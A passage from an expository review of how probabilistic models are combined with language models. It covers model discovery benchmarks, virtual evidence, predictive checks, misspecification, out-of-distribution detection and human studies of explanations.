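ChemBench has 57 simulated reactions, and Murphy ran MDA three times on each. A run passes if its prediction error on new conditions is below 0.05. With all 25 measurements, MDA passed in 78.4% of runs. The main rival, LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas, passed in 15.8%. In the 115 runs where LLM-AutoSciLab produced a usable formula at every budget, MDA's normalised squared error was about 0.35% of LLM-AutoSciLab's. MDA also beat the language model at predicting the speeds directly from the data in its prompt.

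The comparison with LLM-AutoSciLab is somewhat unequal, because MDA's nine starting formulas are the correct answers to nine of the 57 reactions. A version restricted to these formulas, with no language model, passed every run on those nine reactions. They make up 15.8% of the benchmark, which equals LLM-AutoSciLab's overall pass rate. The other 48 reactions give a fairer measure of what the language model contributes. On these, after 15 measurements, the full system's pass rate was 39.6 percentage points higher than the restricted version's. On a subset of 12 reactions, choosing the experiments rather than running random ones cut the error by about two thirds.

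For GlucoseBench, Murphy adapted a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. MDA receives two six-hour episodes for a patient and then chooses four more from a list of meals and insulin doses. It must then predict how the same patient will respond to 12 new combinations, given the first 45 minutes of each response. It predicted glucose much better than either of two standard statistical methods or the language model alone. It did no better than the statistical methods on insulin, which is easier to predict.

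After six episodes with one patient, a single model had 99.81% of the weight. That percentage compares the model with the others in the pool and isn't the probability that it is right. No candidate could have been the simulator's true model, because the simulator has 13 hidden quantities and MDA limits its own models to six. Murphy notes that the weights assign nothing to models that nobody has proposed.

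The candidates' hidden quantities also have names that suggest roles in the body, such as a fast or slow stage of digestion. Murphy warns that these names do not establish that the quantities correspond to anything physiological. If a language model writes `qslow` in a program, someone still has to decide what would count as measuring it. Until then, the variable is more like an unlabelled latent variable in a deep generative model than its name suggests.

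NeuronBench consists of six simulated neurons, each with an additional mechanism that MDA has to identify. MDA starts with two recordings and chooses eight more from 90 patterns of electric current. Murphy scores its predictions of six features, such as the number of spikes, for 24 new patterns. Predictions score 1 if they are off by three spikes in every count and by 12 and 8 millivolts in two voltages.

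A neuron's membrane contains channels that open and close at random. A deterministic model replaces this randomness with its average, while a stochastic model simulates it. On one neuron, after ten recordings, MDA scored 0.38 with stochastic dynamics and 7.41 with deterministic dynamics, but the two versions also fitted and weighted the models differently. When the fitting and weighting methods were the same, stochastic dynamics reduced the error by between 71% and 80% across all six neurons.

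The choice affects the explanation as well as the prediction. In a separate test, Murphy compared a plain neuron with one that had an extra current. With about 1,000 channels or fewer, the deterministic calculation gave the wrong one high confidence. Both candidate mechanisms were readable, but the error came from an assumption about noise that a reader interested in mechanisms might well skip.

### A readable law that was wrong

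One of the ChemBench reactions follows fractal kinetics. Its speed is k E A^α, where E is the amount of enzyme, A is the concentration of the main ingredient, and k and α are constants. After 15 measurements MDA returned

speed = k E Aⁿ / (Kⁿ + Aⁿ)

This is the Hill equation, which biochemists use for many real enzymes. When A is far below K, the denominator barely changes and the formula behaves like a power of A, as the true law does. At high concentrations the Hill equation levels off, because the enzyme has no more capacity, while the true speed keeps rising. MDA's error was 0.115, more than twice the pass limit. LLM-AutoSciLab passed with an error of 0.018. Its formula contained all seven inputs, but the exponents were almost zero for the three irrelevant substances and 0.998 for the enzyme.

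A chemist would probably prefer MDA's formula on sight and draw a false conclusion from it about what happens at high concentrations. The rival's formulas are not generally better. For the reaction where MDA's law wrongly included the acidity, the rival's formula raised the temperature to the power of 25.8 and had an error of 0.750. Murphy judges models by their predictions, not by whether they recover the true mechanism, but the Hill equation predicted poorly and also failed to recover the mechanism.

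The language model can also affect the score through the range of values it sets for each constant after seeing data. Full Bayesian scoring averages a model's fit over the whole range, so excluding values that fit badly raises the score. Suppose a language model changes a range from 0–100 to 4–6, and nearly all the values that fit the data lie between 4 and 6. The score then rises by a factor of about 50, or 17 decibans, although the model's predictions stay the same. That is more than the 13.7 decibans by which low flow supported a blocked filter. Murphy acknowledges the problem and suggests setting the ranges from physical knowledge before seeing any results, or scoring the new ranges only on later data. The BIC weights used for ChemBench and GlucoseBench avoid most of this effect because they contain no term for the width of the range.

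### Earlier and parallel systems

Michael Li, Emily Fox and Noah Goodman described a simpler loop in 2024. A language model writes a probabilistic program, software fits it to the data, and the language model then criticises the result and revises the program. Murphy compared MDA with Box's Apprentice, an agent of this type, on seven small problems. Box's Apprentice keeps one model at a time and uses the language model to choose the next experiment. MDA predicted far better on one problem and about as well or better on the others. Both systems did worse than a constant guess on a problem with only eight answers from six students, which is too little data for any method of searching for models to overcome.

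Two recent systems, auto-psych and AutoCog, apply much the same idea to psychology. Language models write competing theories of human behaviour as programs, and the systems test these theories on online participants. Murphy reports that AutoCog found a new rule for how people combine several cues in a decision, then confirmed it with fresh participants. Language models can also write programs that game-playing agents use to plan. In BED-LLM, by contrast, the language model supplies the probabilities. The system chooses informative questions much as MDA chooses experiments, but it has no explicit model for a user to inspect.

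In 2023 Lionel Wong, Goodman and colleagues proposed using a language model to translate ordinary sentences into a probabilistic program. A general statement such as "worn bearings usually make the pump vibrate" would become part of the model. "This pump was vibrating on Monday" would become an observation, and "Is the bearing worn?" would become a query. The inference software then computes the answer from the program. A user can read the translated code, but has to compare it with the original sentences to check the translation. If the program treats the report about Monday as a general fact about pumps, it will give wrong answers about every other pump.

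### Turning a note into evidence

Suppose the flow is low and a technician has written "rattling a bit again" in the log. A language model classifies the note as a report of strong vibration. If the program enters strong vibration as a fact, the probability of a worn bearing rises from 0.165 to 0.780. But the technician may have heard a loose panel, or the language model may have misunderstood the note.

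Virtual evidence allows for this doubt. Instead of setting V to true, the program enters a likelihood ratio, which states how much more probable the classification is if the pump really is vibrating strongly than if it isn't. Suppose the language model reports strong vibration for 80% of notes about strongly vibrating pumps and for 20% of notes about other pumps. The ratio is then 4 to 1. To find out what this implies about the bearing, the program averages over whether the pump was really vibrating:

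P(note | worn) / P(note | sound) = (4 × 0.90 + 0.10) / (4 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 3.2

Given low flow, the odds of a worn bearing are 0.197. Multiplying them by 3.2 gives 0.635, which is a probability of 0.388.

| How the program treats the note | P(worn bearing) | P(blocked filter) |
|---|---|---|
| ignores it | 0.165 | 0.721 |
| enters it as a 4 to 1 ratio | 0.388 | 0.591 |
| enters it as certain vibration | 0.780 | 0.362 |

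How one short note is treated therefore determines whether the operator checks the filter or the bearing first. With the 4 to 1 ratio, the probability that the pump really is vibrating strongly is only 0.484, because strong vibration was fairly unlikely beforehand.

The ratio is also easy to confuse with the language model's confidence. Suppose the language model gives an 80% probability of strong vibration. The right ratio depends on the probability it started from, which can't be determined from the 80% alone. If it started from even odds, the ratio is 4 to 1. If it started from the 9.25% of pumps that vibrate strongly, the ratio is 39 to 1. Entering 39 to 1 instead of 4 to 1 raises the probability of a worn bearing from 0.388 to 0.706.

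Leonelli recommends entering what a language model reads in text as virtual evidence, so that the Bayesian network's knowledge of the domain can limit the effect of a sudden, unjustified rise in the language model's confidence. This works only if the likelihood ratio is modest. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would give a worn bearing a probability of 0.777, almost the same as if the evidence were certain. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has worked out when a language model's token probabilities yield valid ratios. Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, similarly warns that confidences taken from token probabilities vary between models and with the wording of the question.

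It is safer to measure the language model's error rates on notes about pumps whose vibration was also measured than to rely on the model's own confidence. This takes labelled notes, and the rates may change when a new technician writes in a different style. The program must also count each note only once. If the language model reads the note again and the program enters a second 4 to 1 ratio, the probability of a worn bearing rises to 0.620 without any new evidence about the pump.

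### A network that decides and a language model that reads

Leonelli's Glassbox Framework would use this method for official decisions, such as whether someone is entitled to a benefit. A language model reads the claimant's file and suggests values for the variables in a Bayesian network. The network calculates the probability of eligibility and checks whether the values make sense together. If they don't, it prompts the language model to reread the file with a narrower question. When the conflict is resolved, a language model puts the result into words.

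Leonelli illustrates this with an imaginary file. The language model assigns high confidence to the claimant being unemployed, but it also finds weak signs of regular income. In the network, employment affects income, so the network flags this combination as improbable. The language model then looks specifically at evidence such as bank statements and freelance contracts, and concludes that the claimant has no income.

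| Variable | What the language model extracted | Probability from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | unemployed, high confidence | 0.91 |
| Residency | confirmed resident | 0.97 |
| Contributions | 18 months confirmed | 0.88 |
| Income, on second reading | not received | 0.83 |
| Eligible | (calculated) | 0.87 |

A claimant could use the table to challenge a single line, such as the contribution record. The table also gives eligibility a higher probability than the least certain condition, which is at 0.83. That would be impossible if a claimant had to meet all four conditions, so either the network allows some people to qualify without meeting every condition, or the figures are only for illustration. The trace doesn't include the conditional probabilities needed to tell which. To be useful in an appeal, a trace would have to include them, or at least a reference to them.

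The second reading may also introduce bias, because it happens only when the extracted values conflict with the network's predictions. If the language model overlooks a payment and the file still looks normal, nobody checks it again. But if an unemployed claimant really has freelance income, the file gets a second reading, and the language model may replace the correct answer with a more typical one. Checking a random sample of unflagged files would at least show how often the language model overlooks payments in them.

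To save computation, the framework uses only the part of the network that is relevant to a case. If the language model's first reading determined which part that was, a misreading could remove the variable that would have exposed the mistake. Leonelli therefore keeps employment, income, residency and contributions in every benefit calculation. The framework drops other variables only after checking against the network that they are independent of the rest, given the evidence.

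The Glassbox Framework is a proposal. Leonelli has not built it, and there is no experiment to show how often it would read a file correctly. Leonelli lists five unsolved problems:

- **Meaning:** The same fact can appear as a plain statement, a denial or an indirect financial clue, and some legal concepts may not fit any variable.
- **Structure:** A network learned from past decisions may reproduce officials' habits instead of the law.
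- **Probabilities:** Nobody has a general method for converting a language model's scores into valid evidence.
- **Governance:** Institutions need procedures for resolving disagreements between experts, approving changes and hearing challenges.
- **Scale:** A network for benefits cannot simply be reused for medical triage or criminal liability.

The problem of meaning is probably the hardest to notice in use. Leonelli describes a case where the software regularly misses language expressing an important condition. The system may then estimate that the condition is more probable when the text contains no sign of it. The network's structure would not reveal this, and the trace would look coherent. Leonelli adds that a badly specified network may seem more authoritative than a language model's bare answer because its trace is so orderly. Storing the sentence from the file beside each extracted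 value would help a claimant spot a misreading, but not a relevant sentence that the language model missed.

Soru proposes a similar division of labour for facts published on the web. In one example, a security camera films somebody carrying a box to a garden gate at 22:04. The camera's software supplies uncertain observations, the police supply the local burglary rate, and the household's records show whether a delivery is due. Bayes' rule combines these into a probability that the visitor is a thief. If the household cancels its order, one belief changes and the user can see how that affects the probability.

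Soru also proposes correcting outputs that contradict each other. A vision system might give a probability of 0.9 that an object is a cup and 0.6 that it is a container, but the second can't be lower than the first because every cup is a container. The nearest consistent pair, measured by squared distance, is 0.75 for both. This correction can't determine whether the object is a cup. Soru's article reports no experiments either.

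### Putting the result into words

An operator may not want to read a ledger in decibans. Suppose the pump program enters the technician's note as a 4 to 1 ratio and gives the results to a language model, which writes, "The filter is probably blocked, because the flow is low and the pump is vibrating." The conclusion agrees with the calculation, which gives a blocked filter a probability of 0.591. But the reason is partly wrong, because the note about vibration lowered that probability from 0.721. The sentence also presents vibration as a fact, although the program calculates that its probability is slightly below one half.

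This paragraph explains a transparent calculation after the fact, so it can be checked against a separate record of how the system reached the answer, unlike a language model's account of its own reasoning. The program can remove the note and run the inference again. If the probability of a blocked filter goes up, the note was not a reason to suspect the filter. The developers could require the language model to list each reason in a fixed form, with the evidence, the hypothesis and the direction of the effect, and reject any paragraph whose reasons fail this test. Sentences with blanks for the numbers would be safer still, but duller to read.

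Words for probabilities need similar care. In Leonelli's example, the language model describes both the residency and the contributions as "confirmed", but the network gives them probabilities of 0.97 and 0.88. A letter that repeated the word would hide that the finding about contributions is four times as likely to be wrong as the one about residency.

Omissions are harder to test automatically. A letter could describe all four conditions in the benefit case accurately and leave out the conflict over income, which is what a claimant or an appeal officer would most want to know. There is also no settled way to score such explanations. BoxingGym, the source of Murphy's seven small problems, includes a test in which one agent explains to a novice what it has learned, but Murphy left it out because the scores varied too much. Leonelli's design at least keeps the full trace for audits and appeals,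 so it does not rely on the letter alone.

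## Finding out that the model is wrong

To find out whether a model leaves out a real cause, somebody has to compare it with the world.

### A cause the model lacks

Suppose every pump also has a shut-off valve, which is closed on 8% of the pumps, independently of the two faults. A closed valve lowers the flow with probability 0.90. The pump model has no variable for the valve, so when the operator notices low flow, the program still gives a blocked filter a probability of 0.721. A model that included the valve would give a blocked filter 0.467 and a closed valve 0.414.

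Nothing in the explanation looks wrong. Its ledger starts at −9.5 decibans for the prior and adds 13.7 for low flow, although the full model would add only 9.0. The arithmetic is correct, and the low-flow reading isn't suspicious, since the model gives it a probability of 0.112.

The mistake shows up only in the records of many pumps. In 1,000 inspections, the model predicts about 112 pumps with low flow, with a standard deviation of 10. The true process produces about 176, which is 6.4 standard deviations more. If mechanics open all the pumps, they will find about 77 with low flow, a clear filter and a sound bearing, compared with the 17 that the model predicts. An engineer looking for the missing cause should start with those 77 pumps.

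This comparison is a predictive check. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) lists its three ingredients: a reference distribution that generates simulated datasets, a diagnostic function d that reduces a dataset to one number, and a real dataset. The result is often a p-value:

p = P[ d(simulated data) ≥ d(real data) ]

A value near 0 or 1 means that the real data would be unusual if the model were right. The check can find only mistakes that affect d. If the engineer had counted vibrating pumps, the model would have passed, because a closed valve doesn't make a pump vibrate. Counting pumps with both readings would probably have missed the valve too, because there are about 26 such pumps instead of 21, a difference of only 1.1 standard deviations.

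### Checks before and after fitting

A prior predictive check takes its reference distribution from the model before it is fitted to the data. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) traces this method to George Box in 1980. The check caught the missing valve because the engineer had fixed the model's numbers in advance. It is less useful for a model with vague priors, which can generate almost any dataset, so almost no dataset would look surprising.

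A posterior predictive check, which Donald Rubin described in 1984, fits the model to the data and then simulates from the fitted model. Suppose the engineer reacts to the 176 pumps by fitting the share of blocked filters to the data while keeping all the other numbers fixed. The best-fitting share is 18.3%, although the true share is 10%. Simulations from the fitted model produce about 176 pumps with low flow, so the p-value is close to one half and the model passes the check, even though its explanations have become worse.

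| Model | Low flow per 1,000 pumps | P(blocked filter) after low flow |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 0.721 |
| Refitted share of blocked filters (18.3%) | 176 | 0.839 |
| Refitted leak (0.091) | 176 | 0.467 |
| True process, with the valve | 176 | 0.467 |

The engineer could equally have refitted the leak, which stands for every cause left out of the model. That happens to give exactly the right probability for the filter, because the valve acts independently of the two faults, as the leak does. A failed check therefore shows that something is wrong without showing which number or arrow to change. (In Murphy's system, a failed check is the signal to ask the language model for new candidates.)

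Statisticians have long known that posterior predictive checks are lenient. They use the data twice, first to help build the reference distribution and then to compare with it. According to *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026), p-values from a correct model therefore tend to cluster near one half, when they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A wrong model can also produce p-values near one half. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) adds that this makes even a graphical version of the check hard to interpret, and says the method is popular because it is easy to use and takes little computation.

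The usual solution is to fit the model to some of the data and check it against the rest. Under standard conditions, this holdout check gives uniformly distributed p-values if the model is correct. It also detects overfitting, which a posterior predictive check may miss. However, the smaller sample makes errors in the model harder to detect. With 100 pumps instead of 1,000, the surplus of low flow in the original model is only 2.0 standard deviations. Predicting each observation from all the others makes better use of the data but can take far more computing time.

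Testing on held-out data can't show that the model with 18.3% blocked filters is wrong, because it gives every combination of flow and vibration exactly the same probability as the true process does. Mechanics would have to open some pumps to find the error.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Mechanics can also test the program's calibration by opening pumps. A program is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.72, about 72% turn out to have the fault. Of 100 pumps with low flow, mechanics would find about 47 with blocked filters, but the original model predicts 72 and the refitted model predicts 84. This is the most direct test of the probabilities in an explanation, but it requires cases where the true cause is known.

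A program can be well calibrated without being informative. One that ignored the readings and gave every filter a 10% chance of being blocked would be perfectly calibrated. A well-calibrated model can also lack the right causes. The version with the refitted leak is calibrated for both faults, yet it can attribute the effects of a closed valve only to "other causes".

Simulation-based calibration (Talts et al., 2018) tests the inference rather than the model. Developers draw causes from the prior, simulate data from them, run the inference program on the data and compare its answers with the causes they drew. Exact inference passes by construction, but the variational approximation fails. Of 100,000 simulated pumps, about 2,130 have both low flow and vibration, and about 770 of those have blocked filters, whereas the approximation predicts about 645. The original pump model leaves out valves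 but still passes with exact inference, because the simulated pumps have no valves either. Developers need this test for any approximate or amortised method, along with a predictive check.

A sensitivity analysis changes the assumptions and recalculates the answer. If the prior probability of a blocked filter is 0.05 instead of 0.10, its probability after low flow falls from 0.721 to 0.550. If the prior is 0.20, it rises to 0.853. An operator who saw this range might conclude that the filter was more likely blocked than not, but the right answer, 0.467, lies outside it. Varying the leak would have revealed more, since doubling it to 0.04 already lowers the answer to 0.624. Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers deserve more care, but it uses no real data, so it can't show whether any of them is wrong. It also covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to vary.

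### Why more data may not help

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that made the data. Bayes' rule then has no correct answer to find. As the data accumulate, the posterior usually concentrates on the parameters that come nearest to the truth, where the distance from the true distribution p* to the model's distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

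D(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(x) log [ p*(x) / p(x) ]

This is the average amount by which the model's log-probability for the data falls short of the true one. The nearest model may predict the data well and still describe their causes badly. In the pump example, the posterior for the share of blocked filters is 18.3%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 flow readings and 0.16 points after 100,000. The true share is 10%, so the extra data have only narrowed the posterior around a wrong value. An agent that plans with such a model can do further damage by seeking out situations where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

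The posterior may not even concentrate on the nearest model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which a computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. After heads, it draws x at random between −1 and 1 and sets y to normal noise with mean zero. After tails, it sets both x and y to zero. The best prediction of y is therefore always zero. The candidate models are polynomials of increasing degree, including the correct flat line, all of which assume the same amount of noise at every x. That assumption is the only mistake, and about half the points lie exactly on the correct line.

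With 100 points and polynomials of up to degree 50, the posterior's average curve bent well away from zero. As the number of points grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated models, which predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well. The failure arises roughly because a mixture of many wiggly curves through the origin has little spread at x = 0 and a lot elsewhere, so it imitates the uneven noise that no single candidate can represent. The mixture gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, but its average curve predicts y worse.

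Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. An algorithm called SafeBayes chooses η from the data. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4, so evidence that would normally multiply the odds by 10 multiplied them by only 2.5. SafeBayes predicted much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. Choosing η by Bayes' rule didn't work, and cross-validation and BIC also had serious problems on these data.

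Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to establish whether the same thing happens with real data. Later work gives the remedy mixed support. Pei-Shien Wu and Ryan Martin compared several ways of choosing the learning rate and found cases where the misspecification was too severe for any of them, while a rival method tended to give more reliable uncertainty ranges. Yann McLatchie and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under regularity conditions, the learning rate η hardly affects predictions once the sample is moderately large. Their result need not contradict the polynomial example, because the posterior there fails to settle down in the way such proofs normally require.

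The remedy is of limited use for explanations. Setting η to 0.4 would widen the range for the share of blocked filters by a factof about 1.6 but leave it centred on 18.3%. The program would attach more uncertainty to the wrong explanation, which would still not mention the valve.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A generative model assigns a likelihood to every input, so a low likelihood might be a sign that an input is unlike anything the model was built for. In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested refusing to classify any input whose likelihood is too low.

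In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on deep generative models. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalising flow, a network that converts an image into random noise by reversible steps, so a program can compute the image's likelihood exactly. The researchers then gave Glow images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical house number had a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

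The same thing happened with two other types of network, and when a network trained on pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five networks made no difference. A network trained on house numbers did give the animals and vehicles a lower likelihood, so the effect didn't occur in reverse. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits.

The pump model has the same weakness, although all its variables have stated meanings. The most probable result for any one pump is normal flow and no vibration, with probability 0.817. Suppose the sensors have come loose and the log shows 1,000 normal pumps in a row. Under the model, this log has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁸. A typical log from working sensors, with its particular sequence of low flows and vibrations, has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸⁴, so the log from the loose sensors is about 10¹⁹⁶ times as likely.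 A predictive check would detect the problem, because the model predicts about 112 pumps with low flow and the log contains none.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) explained their own result by pointing out that ordinary samples come from the typical set, a huge number of moderately likely outcomes, and that the few most likely outcomes almost never occur. They proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low.

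A formula from *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take as their starting point, makes the argument more exact. Let P be the familiar data, Q the unfamiliar data, M the model and H the entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. Then

average log M(x) over P − average log M(x) over Q = D(Q ‖ M) − D(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

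For the pump logs, in powers of ten, D(Q ‖ M) is 88 and H(Q) is 0. D(P ‖ M) is 0 because the model is correct for working sensors, and H(P) is 284. The difference is (88 + 0) − (0 + 284) = −196, as before. So data that is simple enough can get a higher likelihood than the familiar data, even when the model is correct for the familiar data.

Researchers have offered other explanations, several of which are compatible with this one:

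- **Variance:** Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN has about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but varies less, so its images lie nearer the centre of the distribution. Turning images greyer raised their likelihood.
- **Local detail:** Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, showed that flows learn how neighbouring pixels go together, which is much the same in all photographs, rather than what the photographs show.
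- **Volume:** Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that the probability of a region is its density times its volume. Simple images occupy a region so thin that the network almost never generates them, despite their high density.
- **Estimation error:** Lily Zhang and colleagues rejected the typical-set explanation in 2021 and blamed networks that had learned the distribution badly.

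Better training alone can't remove the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a density depends on the scale of measurement. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. Recording x² instead makes the density at the first point nine times that at the second, although nothing in the world has changed. However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) warns against concluding that the networks are badly calibrated, since a different test based on the same sort of network worked well.

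More recent networks behave the same way. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that diffusion models give their highest likelihoods to blurry or cartoon-like images, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the original experiment with a modern type of flow. They measured how often the score ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, where guessing would give 0.5.

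| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| Faces | house numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

Their own method, the noise test, runs the network backwards to turn an image into 3,072 numbers, which for a familiar image should look like independent draws from a normal distribution. It then checks whether the numbers have the right spread and whether they are correlated. This is in effect a predictive check on a single image, using diagnostics other than the likelihood. Developers can set the rate of false alarms using familiar images alone. However, the test wrongly flags familiar images with large plain backgrounds, and its score of 0.671 for faces is too low for a safety device.

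Kim and Yoon instead add random noise to each image before scoring it, with more noise for images that a separate pretrained network rates as unlike the training set. This corrects the ranking, but the method works about as well when the flow receives only the noise. In that version, all the information about whether the image resembles the training set must come from the pretrained network.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think the whole approach is mistaken. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on a ratio:

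p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

The best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs uses a ratio: the input's probability density under unfamiliar data divided by its density under familiar data. A model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood under such a model is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly, because the numerator is then constant. But real unfamiliar inputs are rarely spread uniformly.

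Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the familiar data ranks an unfamiliar value as stranger than a familiar one 85.5% of the time. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below zero does so 92.1% of the time, because it ranks every larger value as stranger. They also found in real data that making a model of image features fit worse made it better at detecting unfamiliar data.

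Discriminative networks do not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with detectors based on the classifier's confidence, set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. A network that has learned only to separate cats from dogs has no reason to be unsure about an aeroplane. (How accurately either kind of model classifies data that have shifted is a separate question.)

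An explicit model does have one advantage here, because its designers can write the missing numerator for the failures they can imagine. An engineer could add the hypothesis that the sensors are disconnected, under which 1,000 normal readings are certain. Even if she gave it a prior probability of one in a million, that log would raise it almost to 1. Checking each part of a model separately may also help to locate a failure. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares batches of data by the response of every node in a probabilistic circuit instead of by a single total. In a circuit compiled from the pump model, the nodes for flow could look unusual while those for vibration did not, which would give the engineer a place to start looking for the valve.

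## Testing whether the explanations help people

An engineer with records from many pumps can find the missing valve with a predictive check, but an operator at a single pump has only the program's answer and explanation, and must decide whether to act on them. Finding out whether the explanation improves that decision requires experiments with people.

### What to measure

A good test measures whether people can predict what the system will report and notice its errors, and how often they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The test should record the last two rates separately, because overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose a program gives the correct answer for 80 of 100 pumps. An operator who accepts every answer gets 80 right. An operator who accepts 70 of the 80 correct answers and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones also gets 80 right, but only this second operator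 has some idea of when the program fails.

Liking or trusting an explanation is different from being helped by it. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and people are poor judges of their own trust. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) found that explanations at first changed how people supervised a robot, but the effect faded over repeated trials. The participants' survey answers did not show these changes.

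### Readable weights and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people from an online labour market estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The regression is a readable discriminative model, not a generative one, but its explanation, like the pump's ledger, is a column of numbers that add up to the answer.

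All participants who had the model's help saw the same apartments and predictions, apart from one unusual apartment. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the screen either showed or hid its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom. In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at predicting its output. Their advantage over the other groups was about 0.9 standard deviations, by a rough conversion from the test statistic. People who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model were worst at predicting its output, even compared with people who saw no weights. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy its predictions. People who saw the two-feature model's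 weights copied its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although they reported slightly more confidence in their model.

The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's weights corrected one of its large mistakes less than people who couldn't. The model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it set the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The difference between the groups was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average. For a less odd apartment with two bathrooms, the groups didn't reliably differ in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

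Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the strange layout. People who could simulate the model well had also just written down its excessive price, which may have anchored their own estimate. In the third experiment, participants first estimated every price without the model, and the harm from seeing the weights disappeared. This experiment also measured the weight of advice:

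weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,000,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weights did not differ significantly between the simple readable model and the eight-feature black box.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing task, and the harm returned, at about 0.35 standard deviations. When the experimenters displayed a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, no reliable difference remained. This remedy is harder to apply in practice, because the experimenters wrote the warning knowing where the model failed. A closed valve on the pump produces ordinary readings, so a detector of unusual inputs would not give a warning.

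The participants were lay people using one small regression, and experts might behave differently. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also note that they designed the misleading apartments by reading the model's weights, which would have been harder with a black box. Readability therefore helped people looking for failures but hindered those making repeated estimates. This supports Rudin's argument for readable models more strongly for developers and auditors than for daily users.

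### A robot that opens medicine bottles

In *A tale of two explanations* (2019), Edmonds, Gao and colleagues tested explanations from a robot that chooses its actions by combining a readable model with an unreadable one. The readable model is a stochastic grammar, learned from 64 human demonstrations, that gives probabilities to sequences of named actions such as "grasp", "push" and "twist". The unreadable model is a neural network that predicts the next action from the forces on the gripper.

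The robot made 31 attempts on each of five bottles with each version of the system. The combined system opened the bottles significantly more often than either part alone, while the two parts did not differ significantly.

The researchers then showed 150 people, in five groups, films of the robot opening and failing to open the same bottle. Four groups also received an explanation. Everyone rated the robot's ability to open the bottle, then watched a new attempt without explanations and, at each step, predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The means come from the supplement by Edmonds and colleagues.

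| Explanation | Trust rating (0–100) | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| none | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| planned actions, live | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| forces on the gripper, live | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| actions and forces, live | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| text summary at the end | 70.1 | 59.3% |

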